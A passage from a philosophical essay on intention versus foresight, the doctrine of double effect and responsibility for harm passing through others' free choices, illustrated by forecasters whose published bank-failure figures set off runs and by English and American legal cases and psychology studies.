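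Jonathan Bennett showed that the problem affects Terror Bomber too. The pilot needs the children only to seem dead until the enemy is frightened into surrendering. If they turned out to be alive in a deep shelter, his plan would have worked just as well. On a strict reading, he does not intend their deaths, which weakens the contrast with Strategic Bomber.

Fear is harder to remove from a plan than death is. Bennett's enemy can be mistaken about the deaths, but its fear has to be real. Kamm (2006), in *Terrorism and Several Moral Distinctions*, distinguishes harming people for the sake of terror from using terror for a further goal. Carla's plan involves only the use of terror. Her figure is supposed to frighten depositors, and their fear is supposed to make them leave. Unless she really did not care why they left, the fear is her means. It would still have been her means if they had surprised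 her by leaving calmly, just as someone who sets an alarm clock intends it to ring even if she wakes up before it does. (The failure check misses this, because the plan as a whole would have succeeded.)

Carla's excuse works better for the harm that comes later. She does not need the late depositors to lose their savings, and she would be delighted if everyone got their money back. So someone can intend a panic without intending the losses it causes.

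Philosophers have tried several ways to stop agents from shrinking their aims like this. One is to say that people intend whatever their aim logically entails. Duff considers a man who beheads someone to test a guillotine and calls the death a side effect. The man obviously intends the death, Duff argues, but it is much less obvious that beheading logically entails death, so the rule explains a clear case with an unclear one. The rule also does not cover someone who blows up an airliner in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo, because the link between the explosion and the passengers' deaths is physical. Duff suggests instead that an agent intends any effect that could not possibly fail to occur if the aim is achieved, though he is unsure of this. Even if he is right, the suggestion would not cover the depositors' losses, because everyone could eventually be repaid after a run.

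Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 that what matters is whether an agent intends to achieve her purpose by involving the victims in something she foresees will harm them, even if she does not intend the harm itself. Terror Bomber needs the children to be in the explosion, whether or not he needs them dead, while Strategic Bomber does not need them there. Carla needs depositors to act on her figure, so "I wanted them to leave" counts as an admission under this proposal. But the proposal also covers people who seem innocent, such as a fire officer who sounds an alarm in a crowded theatre. She needs the audience to leave, and she may foresee that a few people will get hurt in the crush. To distinguish her from Carla, Quinn needs a further principle, perhaps about whose good each is serving.

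Judges can settle whether an effect was intended or only foreseen by deciding what the law ought to forbid. During the Second World War a man named Steane made radio broadcasts for Germany after threats to his family, and an English court convicted him of acting with intent to assist the enemy. The appeal court overturned the conviction because he might have intended only to save his family. Duff thinks the answer depends on the meaning of "assist". If it means actually helping the German war effort, Steane could call the help a side effect. If it means doing what the enemy asks for the enemy's benefit, the broadcasts were themselves assistance, and he intended it. A court can choose whichever meaning serves the law's purpose, but it must defend that choice on other grounds. It cannot decide that Steane deserves punishment, define his intention to match, and then cite that intention as the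 reason for punishing him.

### How the law draws the line

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, separates purpose from knowledge. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is her conscious object, and knowingly if she is aware that it is practically certain to follow from her conduct. In these terms, Carla frightens depositors purposely and Bruno does so knowingly. The difference does not always affect guilt, since either kind of killing can be murder under the Code. The Code also rejects one version of Carla's excuse by making it a crime to threaten violence with the purpose of terrorizing someone or causing the evacuation of a building. A person who phones in a bomb threat can therefore be guilty even if she only wanted people to leave.

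English judges have argued about how much the word "intention" covers. In *Hyam v DPP* (1974), a woman had set fire to her romantic rival's house, killing two of the rival's children. She said she had meant only to frighten the rival into leaving the neighbourhood. The trial judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable, and they convicted her. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the conviction by three votes to two. The three judges in the majority disagreed about how likely the foreseen harm had to be: one required high probability, another thought probability was enough, and the third would have accepted a serious risk.

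One of them, Lord Hailsham, returned to the case when the House of Lords decided *R v Moloney* (1985). He recalled that Hyam had checked that her former lover was not in the house and had taken elaborate care not to wake the people sleeping there. He thought this plainly showed that she intended to expose them to danger. Someone applying Bratman's account would look for this kind of evidence, because an arsonist who wants only to frighten someone has no obvious reason to avoid waking that person.

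In *R v Moloney*, a soldier had shot his stepfather during a drunken contest over who could load a shotgun faster. Lord Hailsham wrote in that case that foresight is not the same as intention, though it may be overwhelming evidence of it. The House of Lords confirmed a narrow test for intention in *R v Woollin* (1998), after a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to injure the child seriously, but the trial judge had told the jury that it could find that he intended to if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

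Under the test the judges approved, if a defendant did not act in order to kill or seriously injure, a jury may find the intention required for murder only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant knew it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, also put the test's effect more strongly, saying that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". He added that "intent" need not mean the same thing in every crime.

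These rules are about homicide, but their result for Bruno would depend heavily on which effect a court considers. He is virtually certain that some readers will withdraw their money, so on Steyn's description he intends those withdrawals. He does not intend the bank's failure, to which he gives a forty percent chance. Among the majority's tests in *Hyam*, only the one based on a serious risk would cover the failure. A forecaster who knowingly pushed the panic-prone bank to a ninety-five percent chance of failure would meet all three tests, but might still fall short of virtual certainty.

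English civil courts once assumed an intention to harm in cases where they now require proof of it. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a man told a woman, as a practical joke, that her husband had broken his legs in an accident. The shock made her ill, and a jury awarded her damages, as *Wilkinson v Downton Revisited* (2015) recounts. The man had not wanted to make her ill, but the court imputed malice to him as a matter of law, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*.

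The UK Supreme Court held in *James Rhodes v OPO* (2015) that a court may not impute an intention to cause harm just because the harm was foreseeable. Rhodes, a concert pianist, had written a memoir describing the sexual abuse he suffered as a child. His former wife feared that it would harm their 11-year-old son, who had Asperger's syndrome, and a psychologist gave evidence that the boy was likely to suffer severe distress if he came across the material. The Court of Appeal temporarily barred Rhodes from publishing some passages, but the Supreme Court unanimously allowed his appeal. It held that a claimant must show an actual intention to cause physical harm or severe mental or emotional distress, which a court may infer from the evidence, and that recklessness is not enough.

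The claimant must also show that the words were directed at him or her and that there was no justification or reasonable excuse for this. The judges found it hard to imagine liability under this rule for words that are not deceptive, threatening or possibly abusive. Downton might well lose even now, since he lied and his joke depended on upsetting his victim. Bruno would almost certainly not be liable, because he had a good reason to publish an honest figure. Carla would probably not be liable either if her figure was equally honest, even though she published it to frighten people.

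## Whether foresight without intention is enough for blame

An English court would probably clear Bruno, the honest analyst, but a depositor who lost her savings may still blame him. Her argument has four premises:

1. Bruno's forecast caused the run.
2. He expected it to.
3. He could have done something else.
4. He had no good enough reason for going ahead.

None of these involves what Bruno was aiming at. If they are enough for blame, his honest purpose helps him only if it counts as a good enough reason.

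The claim about causation holds up fairly well. On the earlier figures, the bank had a ten percent chance of failing if Bruno published nothing and a forty percent chance if he published the forecast. If it fails, the odds are three to one that it would have survived without the forecast, assuming that publishing never saves a bank that would otherwise have failed. Bruno also had alternatives, such as staying silent or warning the regulator privately. His expectations are less simple, because he was nearly certain of some withdrawals but thought the bank was more likely to survive than fail. Most of the philosophical disagreement, though, is about whether his lack of intention makes his conduct easier to justify.

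In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick held that we cannot escape responsibility for a foreseen harm by saying that we did not want it. Unwanted consequences that come with the results we want are still, he wrote, "clearly chosen or willed by us". He therefore proposed using "intention" for every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable, and "motive" for what she desires. A man who commits perjury to save his father's life has a good motive and a wrong intention. In Sidgwick's terms, Bruno and Carla both intend the withdrawals, and only their motives differ.

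Sidgwick ruled out one excuse, but others remain. In *Responsibility for Unintended Consequences*, Finkelstein (2005) distinguishes being responsible for something from being to blame for it. Someone who robs a bank because a gangster has threatened her is responsible for the robbery, since she chose it, but the threat may clear her of blame. On Finkelstein's account, people choose the effects they foresee as reasonably likely. Bruno is therefore probably responsible for the bank's failure as well as the withdrawals. Whether he is also to blame depends on his reasons for publishing.

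### Double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm that would be wrong as a means can sometimes be permissible as a side effect. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if she intends only to save her own life and uses no more force than she needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives several later versions. Taken together, they allow someone to cause a serious harm if:

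- the act is permissible in itself;
- the harm is neither her goal nor her means to it;
- the good she does is important enough to justify the harm;
- she has no less harmful way of doing it.

In a standard example, a doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve his pain, expecting that it will also shorten his life. (This premise is mostly false, because opioids rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly.) Defenders of the doctrine of double effect say that she may do this, but may not give the same dose in order to kill him. But she may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even though she would again be aiming only to relieve pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that foreseeing a harm without intending it is never enough to make causing it permissible.

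Bruno's forecast meets some of these conditions more easily than others. Publishing forecasts is generally permissible, and he does not aim at the run. Some traditional versions of the doctrine also forbid producing a good effect through a bad one, and his figure of forty percent is accurate only because savers panic. But the good Bruno hopes to do is give savers an accurate figure, and he could also have done that if they had been calm.

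Bruno has more trouble showing that he had no less harmful option. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take extra risks, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. For Bruno, that might mean holding the forecast for a day while the regulator arranges emergency cash. An analyst forecasting for the panic-prone bank described earlier could not defend publishing 0.95 as accurate, because publishing 0.05 would have been just as accurate and would not have caused a panic.

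Even then, someone has to decide whether an accurate figure is worth the harm. Critics of double effect complain that the doctrine gives little guidance on this, and that the justification for the act comes entirely from whatever principle settles the question.

### Why using people might be worse

Defenders of the doctrine also need to explain why a harm is harder to justify as a means than as a side effect. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) argued that someone who deliberately involves people in a plan that harms them presumes that they are available for her purposes, and that this presumption is offensive in addition to the harm. Carla presumes this about the depositors, but Bruno does not. On Quinn's view, Carla would need a larger benefit than Bruno to justify the same run, though Bruno would still need some benefit.

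Using people is not always offensive, even when it hurts them. For example, a surgeon may amputate a leg as a means of saving the patient's life. Reibetanz raises a different objection in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1998). She argues that people can perform some of the acts that double effect is supposed to permit for the same reasons Quinn finds objectionable, so his explanation would condemn those acts too. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), Nelkin and Rickless keep Quinn's distinction but look for a new rationale. Their version of the doctrine covers cases in which someone has to suffer harm for the good to come about and no lesser harm would do.

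### Judging the act and judging the agent

Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks double effect appeals to people because they confuse whether a person may do something with whether doing it shows that she is a bad person. A doctor who dislikes her patient might enjoy giving him a lethal dose of painkiller that he has asked for and needs. Her enjoyment is a serious fault, but it doesn't follow that the patient has to wait for another doctor.

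T. M. Scanlon develops the point in his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, a symposium with Jonathan Dancy. In his example, a commander asks the prime minister whether it would be permissible to carry out a raid that would destroy a munitions plant, kill some civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. It would be strange for the prime minister to answer that it depends on whether the commander would be intending the deaths or only foreseeing them. It would be just as strange for an editor to tell an analyst that she may publish her figure of forty percent only if she isn't hoping for a run.

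Scanlon still thinks terror bombing is wrong, because it lacks a justification. The rules of war allow deadly force against military targets, with due care and in proportion, and civilians are not military targets even if killing them would shorten the war. A raid that destroys the plant and also demoralizes the public is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. Similarly, if frightening depositors is not an acceptable way to close a bank, Carla and Bruno may each publish their figure only if its value as information justifies the harm. If they publish the same figure in the same circumstances, either both act permissibly or neither does.

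Scanlon allows that intentions can matter indirectly. Suppose you tell a close friend your election strategy, not knowing that she plans to run against you. It would be wrong of her to let you go on, because you are talking to her on the assumption that she has no such plan. Readers may likewise consult a forecast on the assumption that its publisher is trying to inform them. If so, Carla, unlike Bruno, lets them rely on a false assumption, even though the figure is the same.

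McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends the older view, though he thinks it has probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. He agrees that people don't usually find out what they may do by examining their intentions, because they often have no settled intention until they have answered that question. But a terror bomber already knows why he wants to drop the bombs, so he can sensibly ask whether he may drop them for that reason, and McMahan answers that he may not.

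Thomson's character Alfred wants his wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her. McMahan replies that he may, but not with the intention of killing her. Scanlon objects that people cannot choose which considerations strike them as reasons, so it makes no sense to forbid an act only when someone does it for the wrong reason. Sidgwick had noticed a similar difficulty about a man who prosecutes an enemy he believes to be guilty. The man can resist insulting his enemy, which only malice would prompt, but if duty and malice prompt exactly the same act, he cannot decide to act from duty alone.

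McMahan argues that this objection would rule out too many duties. He imagines someone who could save a stranger's life with almost no sacrifice but sees no reason to do so. This person would gain nothing by it and cannot simply choose to see the stranger's need as a reason. If people can have duties only where they can choose the relevant reason, this person has no duty to save the stranger, which is hard to believe.

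McMahan also answers Frances Kamm's argument that a terror bomber's victims cannot object to his reasons, because the bombs do the same thing to them whatever he is thinking. McMahan describes a man whom a murderer is about to kill. You could save the man only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may refuse. But it seems wrong to shoot the man yourself to keep his organs fit for transplant, even though he would die at the same time anyway. Thomson and Kamm accept that killing is often worse than letting someone die, so they seem to accept that a fact about the agent can make an act wrong without making the victim worse off. This weakens the argument that intention is irrelevant because it makes no difference to the victims, though it does not prove that intention can make an act wrong in this way.

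Both sides rely heavily on intuitions about pairs of cases. Moschella reports Uwe Steinhoff's objection that such pairs support double effect only when they differ in something besides intention. When Steinhoff holds everything else constant, he sees no difference in what is permissible. Versions B and C can form such a pair. Anyone who thinks that only B may publish it has to say either that intention matters in itself or that C breaks an understanding with its readers.

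### Permissibility, blame and degree of blame

Much of this disagreement shrinks once we separate whether an act is permissible from whether the agent deserves blame. An agent can do something permissible and still deserve blame, like Thomson's doctor, or do something impermissible and have an excuse. Permissibility can depend on what the agent believes, the evidence available to her, or the facts. McMahan thinks all three standards have a place in moral thought. Version A's forecast might be permissible given what its makers believed about their readers, but impermissible given the evidence about bank runs they could have consulted.

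In a later book, *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon treats blame as a response to what an act means rather than to whether it is permissible, as the London Review of Books' *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts* explains. He can therefore blame Carla more than Bruno for the same act. Jonathan Bennett agreed that a person's final goals, and the harms she will accept in pursuing them, affect how we should judge her, but he doubted that it matters whether she accepts a harm as a means or as a side effect. Carla and Bruno both mean well, and each is willing to see the bank fail, so on Bennett's view Carla may be no worse than Bruno.

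Equal responsibility also does not imply equal wrongness. In *Consequentialism, Moral Responsibility, and the Intention/Foresight Distinction* (1994), Oakley and Cocking criticize consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, for inferring one from the other. Even if people are as responsible for harm they foresee as for harm they intend, causing one may be worse than causing the other. Bruno and Carla could both be fully responsible for what they did, and Carla could still have done something worse.

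### How people judge foreseen harm

People outside philosophy also treat foreseen effects unevenly. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories each. In one, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

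Of the people who read about the harm, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 percent of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally, although in both stories he foresaw the effect and did not care about it. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments around the world, found the same pattern in more than 7,000 people in 2018.

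Psychologists and philosophers disagree about the explanation. Knobe took the result to show that moral judgment is part of how people ordinarily judge whether an act was intentional. Others think that anger at the chairman distorts people's judgment, or that people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing him. Edouard Machery suggested that people think of harms as costs, which we knowingly accept to get what we want. He found a similar difference in a case with no moral element. People were more likely to say that a customer intentionally paid an extra dollar for a drink than that he intentionally got the free cup that came with it.

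The result is awkward for defenders of double effect, because if people call a harm intended because they already think it was wrong to cause it, the intention can't explain why it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who each turn a runaway trolley towards a track worker, one to save five people and the other to save a rare wildflower. The worker's death is a side effect in both cases, so someone who says that only the person saving the wildflower intended it is probably letting disapproval affect the description.

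But Knobe's main question was whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally". In later work he found that people were much less willing to say that harming it was the chairman's intention. That fits Duff's view that we can bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. The answers also don't show that people would blame Bruno as they blame the chairman, who says he does not care about the harm. Bruno may care a great deal about the depositors and still think he should publish.

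### Harm that a forecaster should have foreseen

Version A did not foresee the run, so it did not knowingly choose it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a workman mending a roof in a busy town who throws bricks into the street without looking, unaware that he might hurt someone. Hart held him responsible anyway, because he had a duty to take precautions and was capable of taking them. Finkelstein says most criminal law theorists now agree with Hart, but she holds that people are not responsible for effects they did not foresee and that criminal courts should not punish them for those effects. She points out that everyday practice does not settle the matter, since we get angry with people who forget important things but also accept "I simply forgot" as an excuse.

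Under Finkelstein's view, a service cannot avoid responsibility by refusing to study readers it suspects will panic, because she holds people responsible for risks they knowingly take. Like Zimmerman's view, hers protects a service that never thought of the danger. It also protects one that thought the danger very unlikely.

Hart's standard depends on what each person is able to do, which suggests that greater predictive power brings greater duties. Suppose two services publish the same alarming figure without checking how readers will react. One has a well-tested model of its readers and could have checked in a minute, while the other has only the bank's accounts. The first has less excuse for not checking. A service that can predict reactions can also compare different wordings and release times before it publishes, so holding it to a higher standard does not simply penalize it for forecasting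 well. It has a duty to use that ability, but not to prevent every harm it can predict, since preventing some harms may cost too much or keep something important from readers. Whether a publisher without such a model must build one depends on the cost and on how much harm the publisher has reason to expect.

Even a careful forecaster cannot predict everyone who will suffer. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, imagines that Ali sets up an explosion in a quarry where hikers often walk, and neglects to put up a fence. The hikers escape, but the explosion injures a paraglider whom a freak storm has blown in from miles away. Slavny argues that Ali wrongs her, although nobody could have foreseen her arrival, because the care he owed the hikers would have prevented the accident. If nobody ever came near the quarry, Ali would have had no reason to build a fence and would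 not have wronged her. By this reasoning, a version A that carelessly ignores its own bank's depositors may also wrong customers of another bank that the panic unexpectedly brings down.

### What follows for version B

Suppose version B could have prevented the run by giving the regulator a day's notice, with very little harm to readers. Defenders of double effect would condemn it for ignoring a less harmful option. Sidgwick would reject the excuse that it did not want the run, and Finkelstein would hold it responsible for an effect it chose. Scanlon could call publishing the forecast impermissible without asking what B intended. None of them would need to show that B intended anything worse than an accurate forecast.

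Suppose B had no gentler option, and the value of an accurate figure to readers justified the harm. Defenders of double effect could then permit B to publish while forbidding a version C that published the same figure to start a run. Quinn would also let C publish, but only if the benefit were larger. Thomson and Scanlon would say that C's aim does not by itself make publishing impermissible, though it may show something bad about the people behind C. On Finkelstein's view, B would still be responsible for the run but not to blame for it.

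## Harm that passes through other people's choices

The depositors withdrew their money themselves, so even a service that was wrong to publish its prediction could blame them for the run. Lawyers have long argued about this kind of defence, because harm often reaches its victims through somebody else's decision.

### Acts that break the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the defence its best-known form in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). Suppose one person creates a dangerous situation and a second person, not working with her, exploits it. If his act is "free, deliberate, and informed", she is normally not responsible for the result. In the usual metaphor, his act breaks the chain of causation.

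In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Kennedy had supplied a syringe of heroin to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the injection, because informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions. In *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Du Bois-Pedain (2021) finds it strange that the judges treated an addict craving his next fix as a model of free choice.

People who accept the principle can agree that the first person helped to bring the harm about, because their claim is about whose doing it was. Hart and Honoré, in a passage quoted in Steward's *Causing Things and Doing Things* (2014), start from the plainest cases of responsibility, in which someone pushes or breaks a thing with her own hands. If she carelessly starts a fire and it spreads in the normal way, that seems like a longer version of the same thing. But if the harm also needs another person's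 decision, it no longer seems like the plain cases, and we don't say simply that she did it. According to Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, psychological experiments support Hart and Honoré's view that people look for two features in a cause, abnormality and choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré also argued that if responsibility passed freely through other people's acts, a student's success in an exam would belong to her no more than to her parents, her teacher, her doctor or whoever paid her grant.

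### Frightened people

The principle protects the first person only if the second acted freely. Glanville Williams, who defended it in 1989, made an exception for people acting under "intimidation or other pressure or stress" that the first person had caused. Fear is a clear example, and courts made this exception long before Williams described it.

In 1770 a man named Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small firework, into a crowded market house in Somerset. It landed on a gingerbread stall, and a man named Willis threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It then landed on Ryal's stall, and Ryal did the same. The squib hit Scott in the face, exploded and put out one of his eyes. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), three of the four judges held Shepherd liable. Chief Justice de Grey said that Willis and Ryal were not free agents, since they acted "under a compulsive necessity for their own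 safety and self-preservation". William Blackstone dissented, mainly because he thought Scott had brought the wrong kind of lawsuit, but he also pointed out that the two men could have thrown the squib into the street.

Shortly before the end of a theatre performance, the defendant in *R v Martin* (1881) put out the gaslights on a staircase and placed an iron bar across a doorway that the audience had to use. People panicked, rushed down in the dark and crushed those in front against the bar. The court upheld his conviction for inflicting grievous bodily harm, although the audience had done the pushing.

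In *R v Roberts* (1971), a young woman jumped from a moving car because the driver was making sexual advances and pulling at her coat. The court asked whether someone could reasonably have foreseen her reaction, not how free her decision was, and said that only a "daft" or wholly unexpected reaction would break the chain of causation. Du Bois-Pedain points out that this test is hard to reconcile with Hart and Honoré's principle, because a daft leap is no freer than a sensible one. In *R v Blaue* (1975), which she also discusses, a woman who had been stabbed refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons. Her decision was carefully considered, yet the court held that her attacker had caused her death.

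If fear makes a depositor's withdrawal less free, responsibility for it shifts back to whoever frightened her. But fear comes in degrees. Willis had seconds to get rid of a burning firework, while a depositor who reads the forecast has time to call the bank before she joins the queue. Shepherd, Martin and Roberts had also done something wrong before anyone reacted, but a service that publishes an honest figure may not have.

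*Beatty v Gillbanks* (1882) concerned a lawful act that provoked others. The Salvation Army, a Christian movement, held marches through Weston-super-Mare, and a rival group called the Skeleton Army attacked them. The magistrates forbade a further march and, when Beatty led it anyway, ordered him to keep the peace. The High Court overturned the order. The judges accepted that he had good reason to expect a disturbance, but held that his opponents had caused it. They knew of no authority for convicting a man for a lawful act because he knew it might lead someone else to act unlawfully.

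Like Bruno, the honest analyst, Beatty foresaw the reaction, did not want it and was acting lawfully. But the Skeleton Army had no right to attack anyone, so the judges could reasonably hold it responsible instead of him. Depositors, however, are entitled to withdraw their money, so if their withdrawals relieve Bruno of responsibility, that responsibility passes to people who did nothing wrong.

### When withdrawing is sensible

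Many depositors in a run may not be frightened. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, anyone who expects a run does better by joining it. If a depositor reads the forecast, realises that the others have read it too and calmly moves her savings, she is acting freely, deliberately and on good information.

If a free and informed decision is enough to break the chain of causation, as the judges in *Kennedy* suggested, then the service is not responsible for what she did, because she decided calmly. Oddly, a publisher would then be responsible for a run if its forecast made readers panic, but not if they reacted to it with cool calculation, even though the calculated run might be easier to foresee.

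Hart and Honoré's own wording avoids this because it requires the second person to intend to exploit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly describes the later act as one designed to bring about the outcome. Someone who has bet against the bank and uses the forecast to spread rumours fits that description. An ordinary depositor does not, because she only wants her money back. Her withdrawal is also not abnormal, and abnormality is the other feature that can break the chain. Although many depositors freely decide to withdraw their money, the service cannot point to anyone who freely decided that the bank should fail.

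An entry on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, also called *Causation in the Law*, offers another way to separate the cases. It suggests that we bear more of the risk of what other people do when we give them a reason to do it than when we give them only an opportunity. If a police officer comes to investigate a burglary and steals the victim's wallet, the burglar gave him only an opportunity, but a forecast of forty percent gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money.

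In *Causing Voluntary Actions* (1964), Joel Feinberg argued that people cause each other's voluntary acts all the time. He proposed judging whether an act breaks the causal chain by how expectable it is, rather than by whether it is free. The more expectable the act, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the chain. On du Bois-Pedain's reading, an act can be expectable because people generally do that sort of thing, or because the first actor has special information about how this particular person will behave. Calm withdrawals are expectable in both ways to a service that has modelled its readers.

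Feinberg also considered how much it took to make the second person act. Her own character explains most of what she does if a slight remark is enough to prompt her, but the act belongs partly to whoever moved her if it took a great deal to do so. Du Bois-Pedain applies this to *R v Wallace*, in which a woman threw acid over her former lover. He lived for months in constant pain, hoping to improve, and asked for euthanasia in Belgium only after his doctors had ruled out improvement. Du Bois-Pedain concludes that his attacker caused his death, because only an extreme injury could have brought him to that decision. The jury, which had to decide whether his suicide was reasonably foreseeable, did not convict her of murder.

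In the bank case, this would make the service less responsible for a depositor who withdraws money at every rumour than for one who has never worried before. But nervous depositors are also the easiest to predict. Du Bois-Pedain holds that someone who knowingly exploits a person's weakness cannot excuse herself by saying that the person was easily set off. That rules out this excuse for Carla, who publishes in order to start a run, but not for Bruno, who only expects one.

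On Feinberg's proposal, the more reliably the Skeleton Army attacked in *Beatty v Gillbanks*, the more the attacks would count as the marchers' doing. This is awkward, because a group could then make its opponents responsible for its own violence simply by being predictable. Someone who accepts the proposal can reply that it establishes only a causal link. The marchers could have helped to cause the disturbance without being to blame, because they had a right to march. Bruno would then need a justification of his own, and the fact that his readers chose to withdraw would not be enough.

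### How often people panic

An expected reaction may never happen. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli argued that panic, which he defined as flight in which people lose control of themselves and ignore one another, is rare. He thought people had to believe that they might soon be trapped, and to feel powerless and alone. People who are certain that there is no way out, such as miners behind a collapsed tunnel, do not panic. The dark staircase in *R v Martin* comes close to meeting these conditions, but most emergencies do not.

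Later studies largely support him. Eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979, and newspapers described a stampede for seats. The sociologist Norris Johnson read witnesses' statements to the police and found that people in the crush had tried to help each other, including strangers. Blake, Galea and colleagues (2004) analysed published accounts by survivors of the attack on the World Trade Center and found classic panic or irrational behaviour in only one of 124 cases. Federal investigators later estimated that more than 99 percent of the people below the floors hit by the planes had escaped.

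These studies cannot include accounts from the dead, and survivors may remember themselves as calmer than they were. Quarantelli's definition of panic is also narrow, so a crowd can do a great deal of harm without meeting it.

People have reacted both more and less strongly to public announcements than the announcers expected. In 1973 Swedish radio broadcast a fictional news report about an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which was still under construction. Newspapers reported widespread panic. When the sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues surveyed the area, they found people who had believed the report and been frightened, but no mass flight. In 1979, during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000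 left, most of them in an orderly way.

In 1951 the psychologist Alexander Mintz showed that a group can block its own exit without being afraid. He gave each person a string attached to a cone inside a bottle whose neck let only one cone through at a time. When he offered individuals small rewards for getting their cones out before rising water reached them, and fined those who were slow, more than half of the groups jammed the neck. None of the groups did so when he asked them to cooperate, even when his assistants screamed to create excitement. A forecaster who saw only the word "panic" in the Swedish newspapers would therefore have been misled, as would one who concluded from disaster research that people hardly react at all.

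A run on a bank has the same structure as Mintz's bottle. Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri studied depositors at an Indian bank that suffered a run in 2001, after another bank nearby had failed. Depositors with more money than the insurance covered were more likely to run, as were those who knew others who had run. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict withdrawals but be wrong to expect panic. If the withdrawals are mostly sensible, though, Bruno's responsibility cannot depend on fear having taken away his readers' freedom.

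### Responsibility for another person's free act

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that it need not. Blomberg compares two cases with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*. In Lone Killer, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He shoots at Mouzone, knowing the shot has an eighty percent chance of killing him, and Mouzone dies.

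In Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved. Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer also knows that if he tells Omar the truth, there is an eighty percent chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Stringer tells Omar, intending Mouzone to die. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable in Testimony, but argues that he is as blameworthy for the killing there as he is in Lone Killer. In both cases, Stringer directly controls only his own decision and bodily movements. He doesn't control the bullet after he pulls the trigger, but we still hold him responsible for the death because his act caused it in roughly the way he intended and foresaw. When he speaks to Omar, his words also cause the death in roughly the way he intended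 and foresaw. Blomberg considers Stringer "fully blameworthy", meaning that he has no excuse and that his blame matches the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar can be fully blameworthy too.

One objection is that Stringer has much less control over Omar than over a gun. Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and change his mind. Blomberg replies that a murderer could also use a long, fragile mechanical contraption, and would be no less to blame if it worked. On this view, the murderer's responsibility depends on whether he can foresee the result. Blomberg quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark about someone who is unusually good at predicting such chains of events: "you can kill in ways that I cannot". A forecaster with a better model of how people will react can therefore be responsible for more of their acts.

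Stringer cannot defend himself by saying that he told the truth. Blomberg imagines a third case, Deception, in which Mouzone is innocent and Stringer persuades Omar with fabricated evidence. Many people would readily blame Stringer for that killing. But whether he lied or told the truth, he could foresee Omar's reaction equally well and wanted the same result. If Blomberg is right, an accurate figure does not protect Carla from blame either.

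The argument is weaker against Bruno. Blomberg's principle for passing blame from an act to its result covers results the agent intended. Blomberg thinks someone who recklessly or negligently leads another to do wrong can also be responsible for that wrong, but is not fully to blame. The principle also requires the agent's own act to be blameworthy. Stringer's remark is blameworthy because of what he meant it to do. If Bruno was justified in publishing, there is no blame to pass on to the run, though he could still be responsible for it, as on Finkelstein's view.

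Blomberg assumes that people can deserve more blame because of how things turn out. Anyone who denies this, as Zimmerman does, will judge Stringer and Bruno on their decisions alone. But this view does not restore Hart and Honoré's principle, because it makes the bullet as irrelevant to Stringer's blame as Omar's choice.

### How people share out the blame

Ordinary judgments give Hart and Honoré some support. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, cite experiments in which people blamed someone less for a selfish act if she carried it out through an intermediary, even when she knew what he would do and had involved him for that reason.

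Phillips and Shaw studied how the intentions of the person in the background affect blame for the person who acts. They had 78 American adults read about a government in the 1950s that destroyed farm machinery and food stores. Hungry workers then raided a village, stole its food and killed people. In one version, the government had planned this to start a war. In the other, it had destroyed the food by accident. The workers faced the same shortage in both versions and knew nothing of any plan.

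Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each party should be blamed for the attack, with higher numbers meaning more agreement. The average rating for the workers was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the raid. For the government, the averages were 5.05 and 6.27, respectively.
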